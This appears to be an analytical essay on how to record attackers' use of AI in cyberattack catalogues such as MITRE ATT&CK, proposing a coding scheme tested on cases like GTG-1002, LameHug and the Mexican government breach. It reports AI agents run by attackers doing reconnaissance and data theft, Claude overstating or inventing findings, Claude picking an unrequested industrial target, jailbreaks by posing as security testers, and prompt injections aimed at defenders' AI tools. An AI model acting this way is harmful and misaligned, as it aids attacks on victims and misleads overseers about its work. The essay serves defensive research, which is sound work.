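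Analysts could count AI sub-techniques such as "Account Discovery: AI-Run", but adding them would inflate the number of rows because ATT&CK has only two levels. Of the 22 rows that name Claude Code, 11 are for whole techniques and 11 are for sub-techniques such as Vulnerability Scanning (T1595.002). MITRE would have to put an AI version beside Vulnerability Scanning rather than underneath it, so an analyst would need two rows for one scan. The 11 technique rows could become AI sub-technique rows. The 11 sub-technique rows would stay, and the page would gain nine AI rows rather than 11, because two pairs share a parent technique. The page would grow from 26 rows to 35 with no change in what the attackers did. A researcher who counted rows could easily conclude that attackers with AI use a wider range of techniques.

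Another drawback is that adding one AI sub-technique to each of the 227 techniques would increase the number of sub-techniques by almost half. MITRE could try to add only the ones attackers need, but that may not exclude many, because Anthropic found banned accounts using AI in all 14 tactics of an earlier version of the catalogue and in 482 entries. The additions would also fit MITRE's own criteria poorly. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018), the paper on how MITRE designed the catalogue, treats differences in how defenders detect or prevent a behaviour as one reason to make it a separate technique. Looking up accounts, for example, leaves much the same traces whether a person or an AI types the command.

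A new tactic for AI use is the worst fit, because a tactic is an attacker's goal and AI is a means. When MITRE changed its tactics in version 19, it split Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment, both of which are goals an attacker might have. ATT&CK shows each tactic as a column and lists a technique in two columns if it serves two goals, but that placement applies to every use of the technique. If MITRE put Account Discovery in an AI column, every past case of account discovery would appear there, including those from years before language models. The column would therefore need its own techniques, which would bring back the problems of adding techniques and give people another column to explain.

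Version 20 has 61 campaigns, and one person could probably go through them in a few days and add an attribute to each one that involved AI. Readers could then find C0062 and the AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure that MITRE added in October. But the attribute wouldn't distinguish C0062 from a campaign in which someone used AI to translate one email. It would also miss many cases, because MITRE often links behaviour to a group without assigning it to a campaign. For example, MITRE records APT42 and Kimsuky querying AI services only under the groups.

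The attribute on each procedure is the best of the five. C0062 would keep its 26 rows, and 22 of them would record a "yes" for model involvement. The row for getting access to Claude Code would be a "no", since the model did nothing in that step, although the technique shows that the attackers had a model. The rows for hacking tools, servers and stolen credentials would be "not stated". A researcher could then search for every campaign in which a model carried out account discovery, or compare the use of models in discovery and exfiltration. A program could mark any campaign with at least one "yes", so nobody would need to fill in a separate value for the campaign.

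This option takes the most work. Version 20 lists 178 groups, 842 pieces of software and 57 campaigns for corporate networks alone, many of them with a long list of procedures. Most of the reports behind those procedures don't mention AI. MITRE could start with new entries and campaigns already known to involve AI, and mark everything else "not examined". The records would be incomplete for years, but researchers could see which entries had not been examined. C0062 is also unusually easy to code because the public report described the model's part in almost every step. For campaigns with vaguer reports, the attribute would be less precise.

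MITRE's focus on behaviour needn't rule out this attribute, because ATT&CK already records tools among its 842 pieces of software. The attribute would be added to the procedure and leave the technique unchanged, so defenders could ignore it without losing anything. Listing Claude Code as software, which MITRE could already do, wouldn't be enough, because each link in ATT&CK joins only two things. One link could show that C0062 used Claude Code and another that Claude Code can look up accounts, but neither would show that Claude Code looked up accounts in C0062.

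### Orchestration and autonomous decisions

In June 2026, Anthropic called for categories that cut across ATT&CK's tactics, in addition to a note of which steps involved a model. These categories would cover orchestration (the coordination of many tools and tasks) and decisions that an AI system makes autonomously. Anthropic argues that a list of techniques leaves out what is new about an operation like GTG-1002, in which the individual steps were familiar but the way a model connected them was unusual.

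C0062 contains evidence for both sides. Only one of its 26 rows, T1588.007, is for a technique that requires AI. This supports MITRE's focus on behaviour and fits the view in Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) that AI does not change attackers' underlying actions.

But the same rows show that MITRE has no technique for orchestration. The row that comes closest to describing it is about the servers, which supported remote commands, coordinated several tools simultaneously and kept the state of the operation between sessions. MITRE filed this under Compromise Infrastructure: Server (T1584.004). Judging by its name, that technique covers taking over somebody else's server, so a reader looking for orchestration would be unlikely to check it.

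MITRE could add orchestration without giving up its principle, as long as the definition described what attackers do, such as "coordinates several tools against multiple targets while keeping a shared record of progress". Some attackers did this with ordinary software before they had language models, and the technique should cover them too. Defenders might see signs of it, such as several kinds of activity starting at once and resuming where an earlier session stopped. The new technique would add one row to C0062, and the attribute on each procedure would still show where the model was involved.

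Autonomous decisions are harder to catalogue. WannaCry, a worm that spread around the world in 2017, found and infected new computers without a person choosing each one. A definition based on behaviour would therefore include WannaCry, which doesn't seem to be what Anthropic has in mind. Excluding it would require mentioning AI, or at least some kind of reasoning, and MITRE would then be cataloguing the tool rather than the behaviour. Victims would also find such decisions very hard to observe because they usually can't see the model.

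A decision also isn't really a separate step in an attack, because every step involves one. In C0062, Claude Code collected data without human direction, and then a person decided whether the data should leave the network. A single row for "autonomous decisions" would cover the collection but leave out the human approval. It makes more sense to record who decided in each procedure's attribute. A plain "yes" there wouldn't show who decided, since Claude Code was involved in both steps.

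## Defining levels and roles of AI involvement

An attribute that records how attackers used AI, not just whether they did, needs a list of possible values. Security companies and researchers have published several such lists since 2024. Most classify attacks by a single criterion, such as the task the attacker used AI for or how independently the AI worked. Attackers' use of AI varies in several ways at once, so real cases often fit two categories or fall between them.

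### Sorting by task

Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (February 2024) described how five state-linked groups from Russia, North Korea, Iran and China had used large language models (LLMs). Microsoft worked on the cases with OpenAI and proposed nine "LLM-themed" techniques for MITRE's catalogues. Each is a task: reconnaissance, scripting, software development, social engineering, vulnerability research, crafting payloads, evading detection, bypassing security features and developing resources.

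These tasks overlap heavily. If an attacker asks a chatbot for a script that switches off antivirus software, an analyst could reasonably file the request under scripting, software development, evading detection, bypassing security features or developing resources, which by Microsoft's definition includes building tools. Microsoft's own analysts assigned only five of the nine techniques to the five groups, and they also used two labels that aren't on the list, one for help with commands after a break-in and one for translating technical material.

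The list also doesn't record the level of AI involvement. A group that asked a model to explain a published vulnerability and a group that had a model find a new one would both get the label "LLM-assisted vulnerability research". This mattered less in 2024, when Microsoft saw attackers treating AI as "another productivity tool" and found no significant attacks that used the models it was monitoring. Microsoft's follow-up, *AI as tradecraft* (2026), groups uses by attack stage and puts vulnerability research under reconnaissance, which makes the uses easier to match to ATT&CK's tactics.

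LevelBlue's *The AI-Enabled Threat Landscape* (2026), a guide for company boards, has an eight-row "taxonomy" with no single basis for classification. One row describes a level of AI involvement (attacks that AI orchestrates), another a method (jailbreaking, or getting past a model's safeguards), another an attack on AI (poisoning the data that models learn from) and another an effect (lower barriers to entry). GTG-1002 fits at least the first two. This overlap does no harm in a briefing, but anyone who counted incidents by row would count some of them twice.

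### Sorting by autonomy or timing

Sophos divides attackers' use of AI into three categories, which it describes as a "gradient of autonomy":

- **AI-generated:** a model produces something, such as code, a fake website or a phishing lure, and a person takes over.
- **AI-augmented:** a model enhances an existing capability "at runtime", for example by cloning a voice during a phone call.
- **AI-orchestrated:** a model carries out the actions, and a person sets the goal and keeps some oversight.

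The middle category depends on when the model runs, while the other two depend on who does the work, so some cases are hard to place. Sophos counts exploits written with a coding assistant as AI-generated, but it counts using AI to automate exploit development as AI-augmented, even though attackers usually develop exploits before an attack. It also puts a series of attacks on Mexican government bodies between December 2025 and February 2026 in two categories, because the attacker used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT to write scripts and some parts of the campaign were AI-orchestrated.

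Sophos' main example of an AI-augmented attack is LameHug, malware that CERT-UA, Ukraine's government response team, found in July 2025. According to *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), published by CERT-UA's parent agency, SSSCIP, the attackers posed as a ministry representative and emailed the malware to Ukrainian executive bodies from a compromised account. The attached archive contained a Python program. CERT-UA linked the attack with moderate confidence to APT28, a group controlled by Russian special services.

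LameHug contains plain-English requests in place of the commands that malware of this kind normally contains. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), a report by Google's threat intelligence group, reproduces two of them. One was for a list of commands to gather information about the computer and its network, and the other was for commands to copy documents from the user's folders. The malware sent these requests to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model hosted by the company Hugging Face, and ran whatever commands came back without any check. It then sent the results to the attackers' server. This was the first time Google, which calls the malware PROMPTSTEAL, had seen malware query a language model in a live operation. The Hacker News' *CERT-UA Discovers LAMEHUG Malware* (2025) noted that the approach's success was unknown.

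A single scale of autonomy can't show both how much the model decided and how little people intervened, because LameHug and GTG-1002 rank in opposite orders on the two measures. Sophos' gradient rates LameHug as less autonomous, which is right for the model's decisions, since LameHug's model answered a couple of fixed requests while Claude Code chose what to probe next in GTG-1002. But people intervened less in LameHug. Nobody approved anything after a victim opened it, whereas a person approved the removal of data in GTG-1002.

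In 2025, Google classified AI involvement by when the model is used, separating attackers who use AI for productivity from malware that calls a model while running. Its table of five malware families "with novel AI capabilities" usefully marks each as experimental or observed in operations. Only PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTLOCK were marked experimental. The table also includes FRUITSHELL, which contains prompts meant to get past defenders' AI tools. This is an attack on AI, and the description does not indicate that FRUITSHELL's operators used a model themselves.

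By May, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was using a different contrast, between the model as a "passive advisor" and the "active participant" in attacks it has become. Neither term fits the North Korean group APT45's use of AI well. The group sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and test exploits for them, which is far more than asking for advice, but this was preparation and didn't touch a victim. Sorting cases by whether AI was used before or during an attack can fail too. The news site CyberInsider, covering Google's September report, describes a criminal who used a team of AI agents both to build and to launch a large credential theft operation in under six hours.

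*Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) adapts the car industry's levels of driving automation into six levels for security tools, from 0 (no tools) to 5 (fully autonomous). The levels partly depend on which of four jobs a system can do by itself: planning, scanning, exploiting and mitigating (fixing the weakness). A Level 3 system can do the first three, and a Level 4 system can do all four. This suits penetration testers, whose clients want their systems fixed. But attackers have no reason to fix anything, so a tool that could break into many companies unsupervised might still be at Level 3. An AI-written phishing email is also hard to place, because at Level 2 the AI helps with planning and a person does the rest.

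Governments have contributed less to defining AI involvement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* repeats a developer's estimate that the attacker in GTG-1002 automated 80–90% of the effort. This estimate gives a good impression of the case, but two analysts could calculate very different percentages from the same logs depending on whether they counted commands, tasks or hours.

### Seven fields

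*Agents of Chaos* (2026) has a better method, though it covers attacks on AI agents rather than attacks that use them. It gives each attack one primary class, based on its "decisive causal mechanism", and records the attacker's objective, the component under attack and the impact as separate dimensions. Disagreement about one dimension then doesn't affect the others. The same approach works for attackers' use of AI. The fields in the table combine the schemes above and are not an existing standard.

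| Field | Allowed values | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|
| AI involvement | Found, none found, not examined, unknown | "Found" requires a specific output or action of a model. |
| Role of the model | Information, content, code, commands, coordination | Go by what the output was for. Software that the attacker keeps is code, and instructions for immediate use are commands. |
| Attack stage | Any ATT&CK tactic | Choose the stage that the output served. If the source doesn't show this, choose Resource Development. |
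| Level of involvement | Advice, artefact, set steps, chosen steps | Choose the highest level that the evidence supports. |
| Timing | Before, during, both | Go by when the model ran. An attack starts with the first contact with the target's staff or systems. |
| Model access | Provider (own account), provider (someone else's account or key), provider (account unclear), self-hosted, victim's own AI tool | Go by who ran the model, not by whether anyone can download it. |
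| Human decisions retained | Every action, checkpoints, launch only | A checkpoint is a point at which the operation waited for a person. |

A coder fills in one line for each step of an attack. If the source is as detailed as the one for GTG-1002, a step is a single ATT&CK procedure. Otherwise, a step is everything the attacker did under one tactic. This makes the Mexican attacks easy to record, because the script-writing and the AI-run parts of the intrusion go on different lines.

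The coder fills in the other six fields only if the first is "found". "None found" means that somebody searched evidence that could have revealed a model, such as the attacker's server, and saw no sign of one. "Not examined" also applies when a public report doesn't mention AI. "Unknown" means that somebody looked and couldn't tell. Coders need this last option for cases like the sign-in with stolen credentials in GTG-1002, but the short form for people reporting an incident doesn't need it. Each of the other six fields can also be "unknown".

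*FragBench* (2026), a benchmark based on 35 incidents, uses a similar scheme. It marks attackers' use of an LLM as directly observed or as likely based on a vendor's inference, and leaves the case unmarked if the use is unknown or unconfirmed. It has no mark for cases in which someone looked for LLM use and found none. A database that covers all attacks needs such a mark to calculate the prevalence of AI use, though a benchmark of AI-enabled attacks does not.

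Two of the four levels of involvement apply when a person carried the model's output to the place where it took effect. The level is "advice" if the model explained something and the attacker did the work, and "artefact" if the model made something the attacker used, such as an email or a program. The other two levels apply when no person was needed to carry the output. The level is "chosen steps" if the model received results from the target and picked the next step, and "set steps" if a person had fixed the sequence in advance.

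Role and level often go together. For example, when the role is information, the level is usually advice. But the same role can occur at different levels. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage operation in which AI agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware, then modified and rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it. The role there is code, as it would be for a student who copied a script from a chatbot, but the level is "chosen steps".

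Model access is worth recording because it determines who might have logs. The same Anthropic report describes data thieves who stole AI keys from a victim's software suppliers and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A provider's logs would have shown this activity under an innocent customer's name. Google also describes attackers who buy access through middlemen or cycle through trial accounts. The "victim's own AI tool" value covers malware such as QUIETVAULT, which steals credentials and then, according to Google, uses AI tools already installed on the infected computer to search for more.

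### Four cases

The phishing lure in the table comes from Microsoft's account of Crimson Sandstorm, a group it links to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The group had a model write several phishing emails, including one meant to draw prominent feminists to a website it had built. The ransomware group in the table is The Gentlemen. According to Sophos, it appears to have used ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for development, and leaked chats from the group support this.

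| Field | Phishing lure | LameHug, collecting documents | The Gentlemen, building tools | GTG-1002, collecting data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI involvement | Found | Found | Found | Found |
| Role of the model | Content | Commands | Code | Commands |
| Attack stage | Initial Access | Collection | Resource Development | Collection |
| Level of involvement | Artefact | Set steps | Artefact | Chosen steps |
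| Timing | Before | During | Before | During |
| Model access | Provider (own account) | Provider (someone else's account or key) | Provider (account unclear) | Provider (account unclear) |
| Human decisions retained | Every action | Launch only | Every action | Launch only |

A yes-or-no field would have the same value in all four columns. Sophos' categories would separate LameHug and GTG-1002 from the other two, but would put the lure and the ransomware group's tools in the same category, even though a company would defend against them very differently.

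Two careful coders could still disagree about every one of these cases. For the lure, they would probably disagree about the stage. One might choose Resource Development, where ATT&CK lists Generate Content, and the other Initial Access, because the email was meant to get the attackers in. The rule favours Initial Access, because otherwise nearly everything that attackers prepare with AI would go under Resource Development, and the stage field would mostly repeat the timing field. Microsoft doesn't report whether the group sent these emails, so the case belongs in a count of how attackers use AI but not in a count of attacks.

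LameHug is harder to classify because the sources support different levels. Sophos reports that the malware generated different commands for each environment, which would make the level "chosen steps". CERT-UA, quoted by The Hacker News, says the model generated commands from "statically entered text". The two requests that Google published contain nothing from the victim's computer, so the model couldn't have adapted its answers to that computer, though it may have worded the same commands differently each time. Since the model received no results, the level is "set steps".

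PROMPTSPY, a program for spying on Android phones, shows what the higher level requires. Google found that it sends a description of the phone's screen to a Gemini model, which replies with the next tap or swipe. The malware carries out that action and can then send the new screen. A coder who had read only a headline saying that both programs "use an LLM to generate commands" would probably give them the same value.

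The coders might also disagree about how LameHug accessed its model. Qwen is an open model, which suggests "self-hosted", but Hugging Face ran it and could have had logs of the requests, so the rule makes it a provider case. The choice of "someone else's account or key" is based on Google's assessment that the attackers were probably using stolen access tokens. A coder who thought "probably" too weak could choose "account unclear" without affecting any other field.

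With The Gentlemen, the main danger is recording too much AI involvement. The leaked chats are evidence that the group used chatbots to develop tools, but they don't establish that a given hospital or factory was hit with one of those tools. Marking every attack by the group as AI-involved would repeat the mistake of counting by attacker. The group's development work should have its own line, and individual attacks should be "unknown" or "not examined" unless investigators connect an AI-built tool to them. If the chats turned out to contain only questions about error messages, the level for the development work would drop to "advice".

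The disagreement over GTG-1002 would be about the human role. Mayoral-Vilches argues that any point at which a human can veto the system keeps that human in the loop. On that view, "launch only" is wrong for the collection step, since somebody could presumably have stopped Claude Code. But an attacker can always stop the system, and an outsider can rarely tell whether anyone was monitoring it. The rule therefore counts only points where the operation waited for a person, so exfiltration is labeled "checkpoints" and collection "launch only".

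That distinction matters because human checkpoints seem to be common even in advanced operations. AI executed or orchestrated most of the cyber operations in Anthropic's September report, while people set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Anthropic chose these cases as its most notable, so they aren't typical of attackers in general.

There is no value for "no human decisions at all", because somebody always starts the program. The closest case so far is exploit_agent, an AI system that Google attributed to Russian-speaking hackers in November 2026. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes how the system compares widely used software before and after a security update, infers which flaw the update fixed, then writes and uses an exploit for it. Google believes this was the first attack to run from start to finish without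 a person in the loop. But the configuration file included instructions on where to enter the keys for the AI services, so a person had to set it up. It therefore gets "launch only", the same value as LameHug, and the two differ in the level field.

People will want one value for a whole campaign. The simplest method is to report the highest level reached in any step, along with its stage, as in "chosen steps, in collection". Averaging the levels would be a mistake because they are ranks. It would give a campaign with one "advice" step and one "chosen steps" step the same value as a campaign made up entirely of artefacts, though the two have little in common.

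### When every attacker uses AI

Defining AI involvement as any use of a model will become less useful over time. Google reports that attackers most often use language models for research and troubleshooting, just as ordinary users do. As search engines, email programs and code editors come with AI built in, attackers will find it hard to prepare an operation without using some. A yes-or-no field for AI involvement will then be marked "yes" for nearly every incident, so it will do little to distinguish one incident from another.

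Mayoral-Vilches had the same problem with the lowest level of his own scale. Level 0 means working without tools, which he concedes is "virtually impossible in practice" because even a text editor is a tool.

The loss of information is easy to calculate. If a share p of the entries are "yes", the average entry carries this many bits of information:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

A yes/no field carries one bit of information when answers split evenly, 0.29 bits when 95% are "yes", and 0.08 bits when 99% are. At 99%, the field is of little use for distinguishing one attack from another, however carefully people fill it in.

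A yes-or-no record of AI use can also hide a large change. Suppose investigators examine 200 attacks in one year and find AI in 180, of which 10 reach "chosen steps", meaning that a model chose its own steps. The next year they examine another 200 and find AI in 196, of which 60 reach that level. The share of attacks involving AI rises from 90% to 98%, which makes the trend look nearly over, but the share reaching "chosen steps" rises from 5% to 30%.

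One response is to exclude incidental use, such as autocomplete or an AI summary above some search results, but it is hard to decide what counts as incidental. If it depends on whether the attacker meant to use AI, analysts would have to guess at intentions, and an AI summary that happens to contain the right password-dumping command may help more than an hour of deliberate chatbot use. The rule for "found" avoids judging intent by requiring a specific output or action of a model. If the only evidence is that an attacker had an AI code editor installed, the coder should choose "unknown".

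This rule removes guesses, but it won't keep the figure below 100% for long, because providers can see specific outputs in their logs even when the use is trivial. A count for each level, published with the number of cases examined, would be a better headline than the yes-or-no figure. Readers could then choose which levels to include for their own question. Someone studying phishing will want everything from "artefact" upwards, while someone deciding how fast defenders must react will probably care only about steps that no person had to carry out.

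Database maintainers shouldn't quietly raise the threshold for "AI-assisted" every few years. If a database included chatbot use in 2026 but not in 2028, its count would fall even if attackers hadn't changed their methods. If each entry records a level of AI involvement, maintainers can change the threshold without altering old entries.

The levels may also become less useful for telling attacks apart. If agents become standard equipment, most attacks could reach "chosen steps" within a few years, and the number of decisions left to humans would then be the more informative field. That number can still fall a long way, since in February the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no known real-world attack that AI had carried out end to end. Coders who rely on finer fields will have to enter "unknown" more often, because establishing what a model did takes much better evidence than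 establishing that the attacker had one.

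## Judging the evidence that an attacker used AI

Public claims that an attacker used AI rest on evidence ranging from a provider's full logs to an emoji in a script. The codebook's evidence basis field records the kind of evidence behind each claim, but coders also need to know what each kind can establish.

Victims usually have the weakest kinds of evidence because they can't see much of the attacker's use of AI. MITRE's *Detection of Query Public AI Services* (2026) acknowledges this limit for the technique it covers (T1682). A company may well catch the intruder at initial access, but it will record the attack as an ordinary intrusion. Victims' records therefore undercount AI involvement even if every victim investigates thoroughly and reports honestly.

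The undercount is probably worse for simple uses of AI. In *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, Dekel and Fakterman (2026) tracked campaigns for Unit 42, the threat intelligence team at Palo Alto Networks. The attackers' autonomous agents used standard tools but left "distinct operational traces". An email polished by a chatbot leaves no such traces. If victims learn to spot agents but not chatbots, their records will make attackers' use of AI look rarer and more autonomous than it is.

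### Logs, prompts and chats

An AI provider's account logs are the most complete evidence, because they contain the requests, the replies and the times of both. Investigators can use them to establish the model's role, its level of involvement and when it ran, but they are much less reliable for judging whether an attack worked. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up during the GTG-1002 operation. It claimed to have credentials that did not work, and presented public information as a discovery. An analyst relying only on the transcript would wrongly count these claims as successes.

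A provider also has to decide which accounts are malicious. The GTG-1002 operators told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Real testers say the same and make similar requests, so a provider can ban a real tester or miss an attacker.

Anyone with a malware file can check the prompts and model calls inside it. They show what the malware's author wanted from a model, but not that the model ever answered. SecuriTricks' *Analyzing the Current State of AI Use in Malware* (2026) summarises Unit 42's examination of two samples. One was a data-stealing program whose connection to OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo didn't work, which the researchers called "AI theater". The other used a model to judge whether a computer was safe to infect before it installed anything. A search for model calls would find both, but only the second used AI during an attack. Such a search would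 also find prompt injections aimed at defenders' tools, like one that CrowdStrike found in a malicious script, according to VentureBeat.

Attackers sometimes leave their chat histories on a server that is open to the internet. These histories can be as good as a provider's logs, and better in one respect, since the server may hold conversations with several companies' models alongside the stolen files. The main weakness of this evidence is that only careless attackers leave it. An agent's notes to itself on the server can also falsely claim success, just as a provider's transcript can.

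Leaked messages between members of a criminal group are good evidence of which tools the group uses, because people are often frank with colleagues. But people also boast, and whoever leaked the messages may have selected or altered them. As with The Gentlemen, such messages rarely connect a chatbot to a particular victim.

### Style and speed

Analysts who have no record of a model's use often infer it from the code. Trend Micro's *Vibe Hacking*, an analysis of two campaigns in Latin America, lists several signs in one program: comments that explain the code to a user, comments that describe each change, emoji in the program's messages and "perfect error handling". In its own analysis of activity in the region, Unit 42 examined a numbered series of scripts and judged the pattern of repeated failures followed by small fixes to be consistent with a language model. If clean code and code that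 keeps failing both count as signs of AI, almost any code could count. Neither company gives an error rate for these inferences.

Researchers have measured error rates for automatic detectors, mostly outside security. OpenAI released a detector in January 2023 that caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written text, and the company withdrew it that July. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) tested seven detectors on essays by non-native speakers and found that, on average, they flagged more than half as AI-written. That is a serious problem for phishing emails, which are often written in a second language. Some later detectors are far more accurate, according to *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), but a three-sentence payment reminder gives them less text to analyze than a long passage.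 For code, *Assessing AI Detectors in Identifying AI-Generated Code* (Pan et al., 2024) found that five detectors performed poorly on solutions to programming problems.

Even a detector with a known error rate gives an answer that depends on how common AI use was to begin with. If a share p of emails are AI-written, the chance that an email flagged by OpenAI's 2023 detector really is AI-written would be:

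P(AI | flagged) = 0.26p / (0.26p + 0.09(1 − p))

If p is 20%, a flagged email has a 42% chance of being AI-written, so most flagged emails would be human-written. If p is 50%, the chance rises to 74%. An analyst can't turn a flag into a probability without knowing p, and the records are usually kept to estimate p in the first place.

Style is also evidence only of who wrote the code, and an attacker can copy an AI-written script from a public website without using a chatbot. Trend Micro has stronger evidence for the second of the two campaigns it describes, which targeted Brazilian financial organisations. Scripts from that campaign contain descriptions of the agent's own reasoning and decisions, which a person would have little reason to write.

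Speed and volume show only that an attack was automated, and attackers used automation long before language models existed. VentureBeat quotes CrowdStrike's figures for breakout time, the interval between an intruder's first access and their move to another system. The average for criminal groups fell to 29 minutes and the fastest took 27 seconds, which an ordinary script could manage. Fast development is similarly ambiguous. Unit 42 saw attackers try to install versions 1 to 9 of a tunnelling tool within two hours. A model could have rewritten the tool after each failure, or the attackers could have written the nine versions over several months and tried them one after another.

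### What Unit 42 found in 405 malware samples

These weaknesses affect the most detailed count of AI-related malware so far, Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026). Unit 42 collected 405 unique files from its own analysis system, the file-sharing service VirusTotal and published research. It used deliberately broad criteria, including files in which AI was a working part of the malware, part of how attackers delivered it or merely part of its branding, so the collection included cryptocurrency miners with "ChatGPT" in the filename.

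Unit 42 then searched customers' data for the 405 files:

| Where Unit 42 looked | Period | Files found | Share of 405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' computers | December 2024 to June 2025 | 12 | 3.0% |
| Files that customers' firewalls and computers sent for analysis | June 2024 to June 2025 | About 15–20 | About 4% |

The other 97% were demonstrations by researchers (the largest group), files that companies used to test their own defences, and ordinary malware with AI branding. Many of the demonstrations would have been useless in a real attack. Some ransomware, for example, directed victims' payments to a Bitcoin address from which nobody can withdraw money.

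Unit 42's analysis is good evidence that a large collection of "AI malware" on VirusTotal reveals little about what attackers are doing. It doesn't measure how often attackers use AI, because Unit 42 sorted the files by whether they reached a customer, not by the strength of the evidence for AI. That evidence varies among the 12 files that did reach customers. Eight belong to FunkSec, a ransomware family that several researchers think a model partly wrote (Unit 42's text mentions seven variants, but its list of files has eight). Unit 42 also cites FunkSec's pace of development, seven builds in six days. For two of the remaining files, an Oyster backdoor and a Rhadamanthys data stealer, it offers a general remark about attackers' habits and a reference to earlier reporting.

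For the last two, the study gives no evidence that the attackers used a model. One arrived alongside AI-branded lures. The other, a fake recipe app that Unit 42 calls a "trojanized AI application", was the most widespread file in the study, reaching more than 50 organisations. Under the codebook, AI involvement in both would be recorded as "not examined".

Searching for exact copies of known files is also likely to miss AI-written malware. Trend Micro notes that agents' scripts differ each time they run, and a changed file no longer matches. Such a search also misses intrusions that involve no malware, which made up 82% of CrowdStrike's detections in 2025. Unit 42's data stops in June 2025, 14 months before publication. Two days after the study came out, *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power from defenders to attackers* (Kapko, 2026) reported the same team's warning that the first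 waves of attacks using AI agents had already arrived. The study and the warning are compatible, since they cover different periods and different things.

### The breach of Mexican government bodies

The evidence from the attacks on Mexican public bodies between December 2025 and February 2026 is unusually good because the attacker left so much of it behind. Gambit Security, an Israeli company, announced the breach in a blog post on 24 February and published a technical report on 10 April, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*. Check Point's *AI attacks are no longer experimental* (2026) notes that researchers learned what had happened only after recovering material from servers the attacker controlled.

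Gambit found that the attacker used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for most of the technical work. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) adds that the attacker hacked several of the victims manually. Check Point omits this detail and describes commercial AI as handling the exploitation throughout "the entire operation". Someone coding the incident from Check Point alone would record AI involvement in the initial access step for every victim.

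Trend Micro reached the case through its own tracking of a Spanish-speaking group. It came across one of the group's servers, which exposed conversations between the attacker and an AI agent running on Claude. The technical details matched the indicators in a published report on the government breach, so Trend Micro concluded that it was the same group. The conversations show that the attacker gave the agent tasks, watched it and interrupted when it went off course. Trend Micro says the group never fully delegated its operations.

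*AI in the Breach*, by the security company Dragos, examines one victim, the water utility serving Monterrey. It describes more than 350 files, mostly AI-written scripts. While exploring the utility's office network, Claude identified a server linked to the industrial equipment, classified it as important although the attacker had not asked for such a target, and tried unsuccessfully to guess its password. Dragos worked with Gambit and used material that Gambit had recovered, so its report is a second analysis of the same evidence. Trend Micro's analysis may also rest on that evidence, if it and Gambit copied the same server.

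Anthropic has its own data. In The Star's *Hacker used Anthropic’s Claude to steal Mexican data trove* (2026), a company representative said that Anthropic had investigated Gambit's claims, stopped the activity and banned the accounts. That makes the use of Claude about as certain as it can be without a trial.

The harm is less certain. In the same article, Mexico's tax authority said it had checked its access logs and found no evidence of a breach, and the electoral institute said it hadn't identified one. Either could be wrong, because VentureBeat reports that the attacker's instructions to Claude included rules about deleting logs. But Claude's reports could also have overstated what was stolen, as they did in GTG-1002. Comparing a sample of the allegedly stolen tax records with the authority's own would settle whether its data was taken.

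Accounts also differ on the number of victims. Paganini (2026), in *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies*, gives ten agencies and a financial institution, based on Gambit's early statements. By April, Gambit's figure was nine agencies. Trend Micro counts six, but only for 27 December to 4 January. Accounts disagree on the number of attackers too, with "a single operator" in Check Point's article and "a small group" in Live Science's.

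Unit 42's account mostly concerns later activity, from April to June 2026, against a Mexican transport organisation and several public bodies. Its evidence that the attackers used AI is the numbered scripts and a copy of NextChat, a program for talking to several models, on one of the attackers' servers. Unit 42 says the attackers left their prompt history visible but quotes none of it, and it takes the names of the models from other companies' reports. This activity should have its own record, because merging it with the earlier breach would make Unit 42's inference look as well supported as the findings from Gambit's chat logs.

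The table codes one step of the earlier breach, the search of the water utility's network. Confidence is high if observers with separate data agree, moderate if one observer has direct evidence, and low if the evidence is indirect.

| Field | Value | Evidence basis | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI involvement | Found | Scripts that Dragos examined, and Anthropic's investigation of the accounts, which The Star reported | High |
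| Role of the model | Commands | The same scripts | Moderate |
| Attack stage | Discovery | The same scripts | Moderate |
| Level of involvement | Chosen steps | Claude's choice of the industrial server, as Dragos describes it | Moderate |
| Timing | During | Claude's use of results from inside the network | Moderate |
| Model access | Provider (account unclear) | Anthropic's ban, which doesn't show who opened or paid for the accounts | High for the provider |
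| Human decisions retained | Unknown, possibly checkpoints | Conversations on the server that Trend Micro found, which may not cover this victim | Low |

Claude also wrote a 17,000-line program for the attacker, who kept and reused it. This needs a separate line in the record, with "code" as the role. The last field is "unknown" because the codebook counts only points where the operation waited for a person, and an attacker can interrupt an agent that wasn't waiting.

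### The dispute over GTG-1002

The evidence for GTG-1002 comes from one company, Anthropic. Critics soon noted that its 13-page report contained no technical indicators, meaning details such as file fingerprints, domain names and internet addresses that other defenders could search for in their own records. Trend Micro could connect its server to the Mexican breach because somebody had published indicators, but without them nobody can make similar connections to GTG-1002.

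Anthropic's description of the operation partly explains the missing file fingerprints and network addresses. The attackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source testing tools and wrote little malware of their own, so file fingerprints would mostly have identified programs that legitimate testers use daily. Anthropic also says it notified affected organisations and shared information with the authorities and industry partners, some of whom may have checked its findings privately. These points explain the missing addresses less well, because the attackers ran dedicated machines for remote commands and a system that received signals from successful exploits, all of which must have had addresses.

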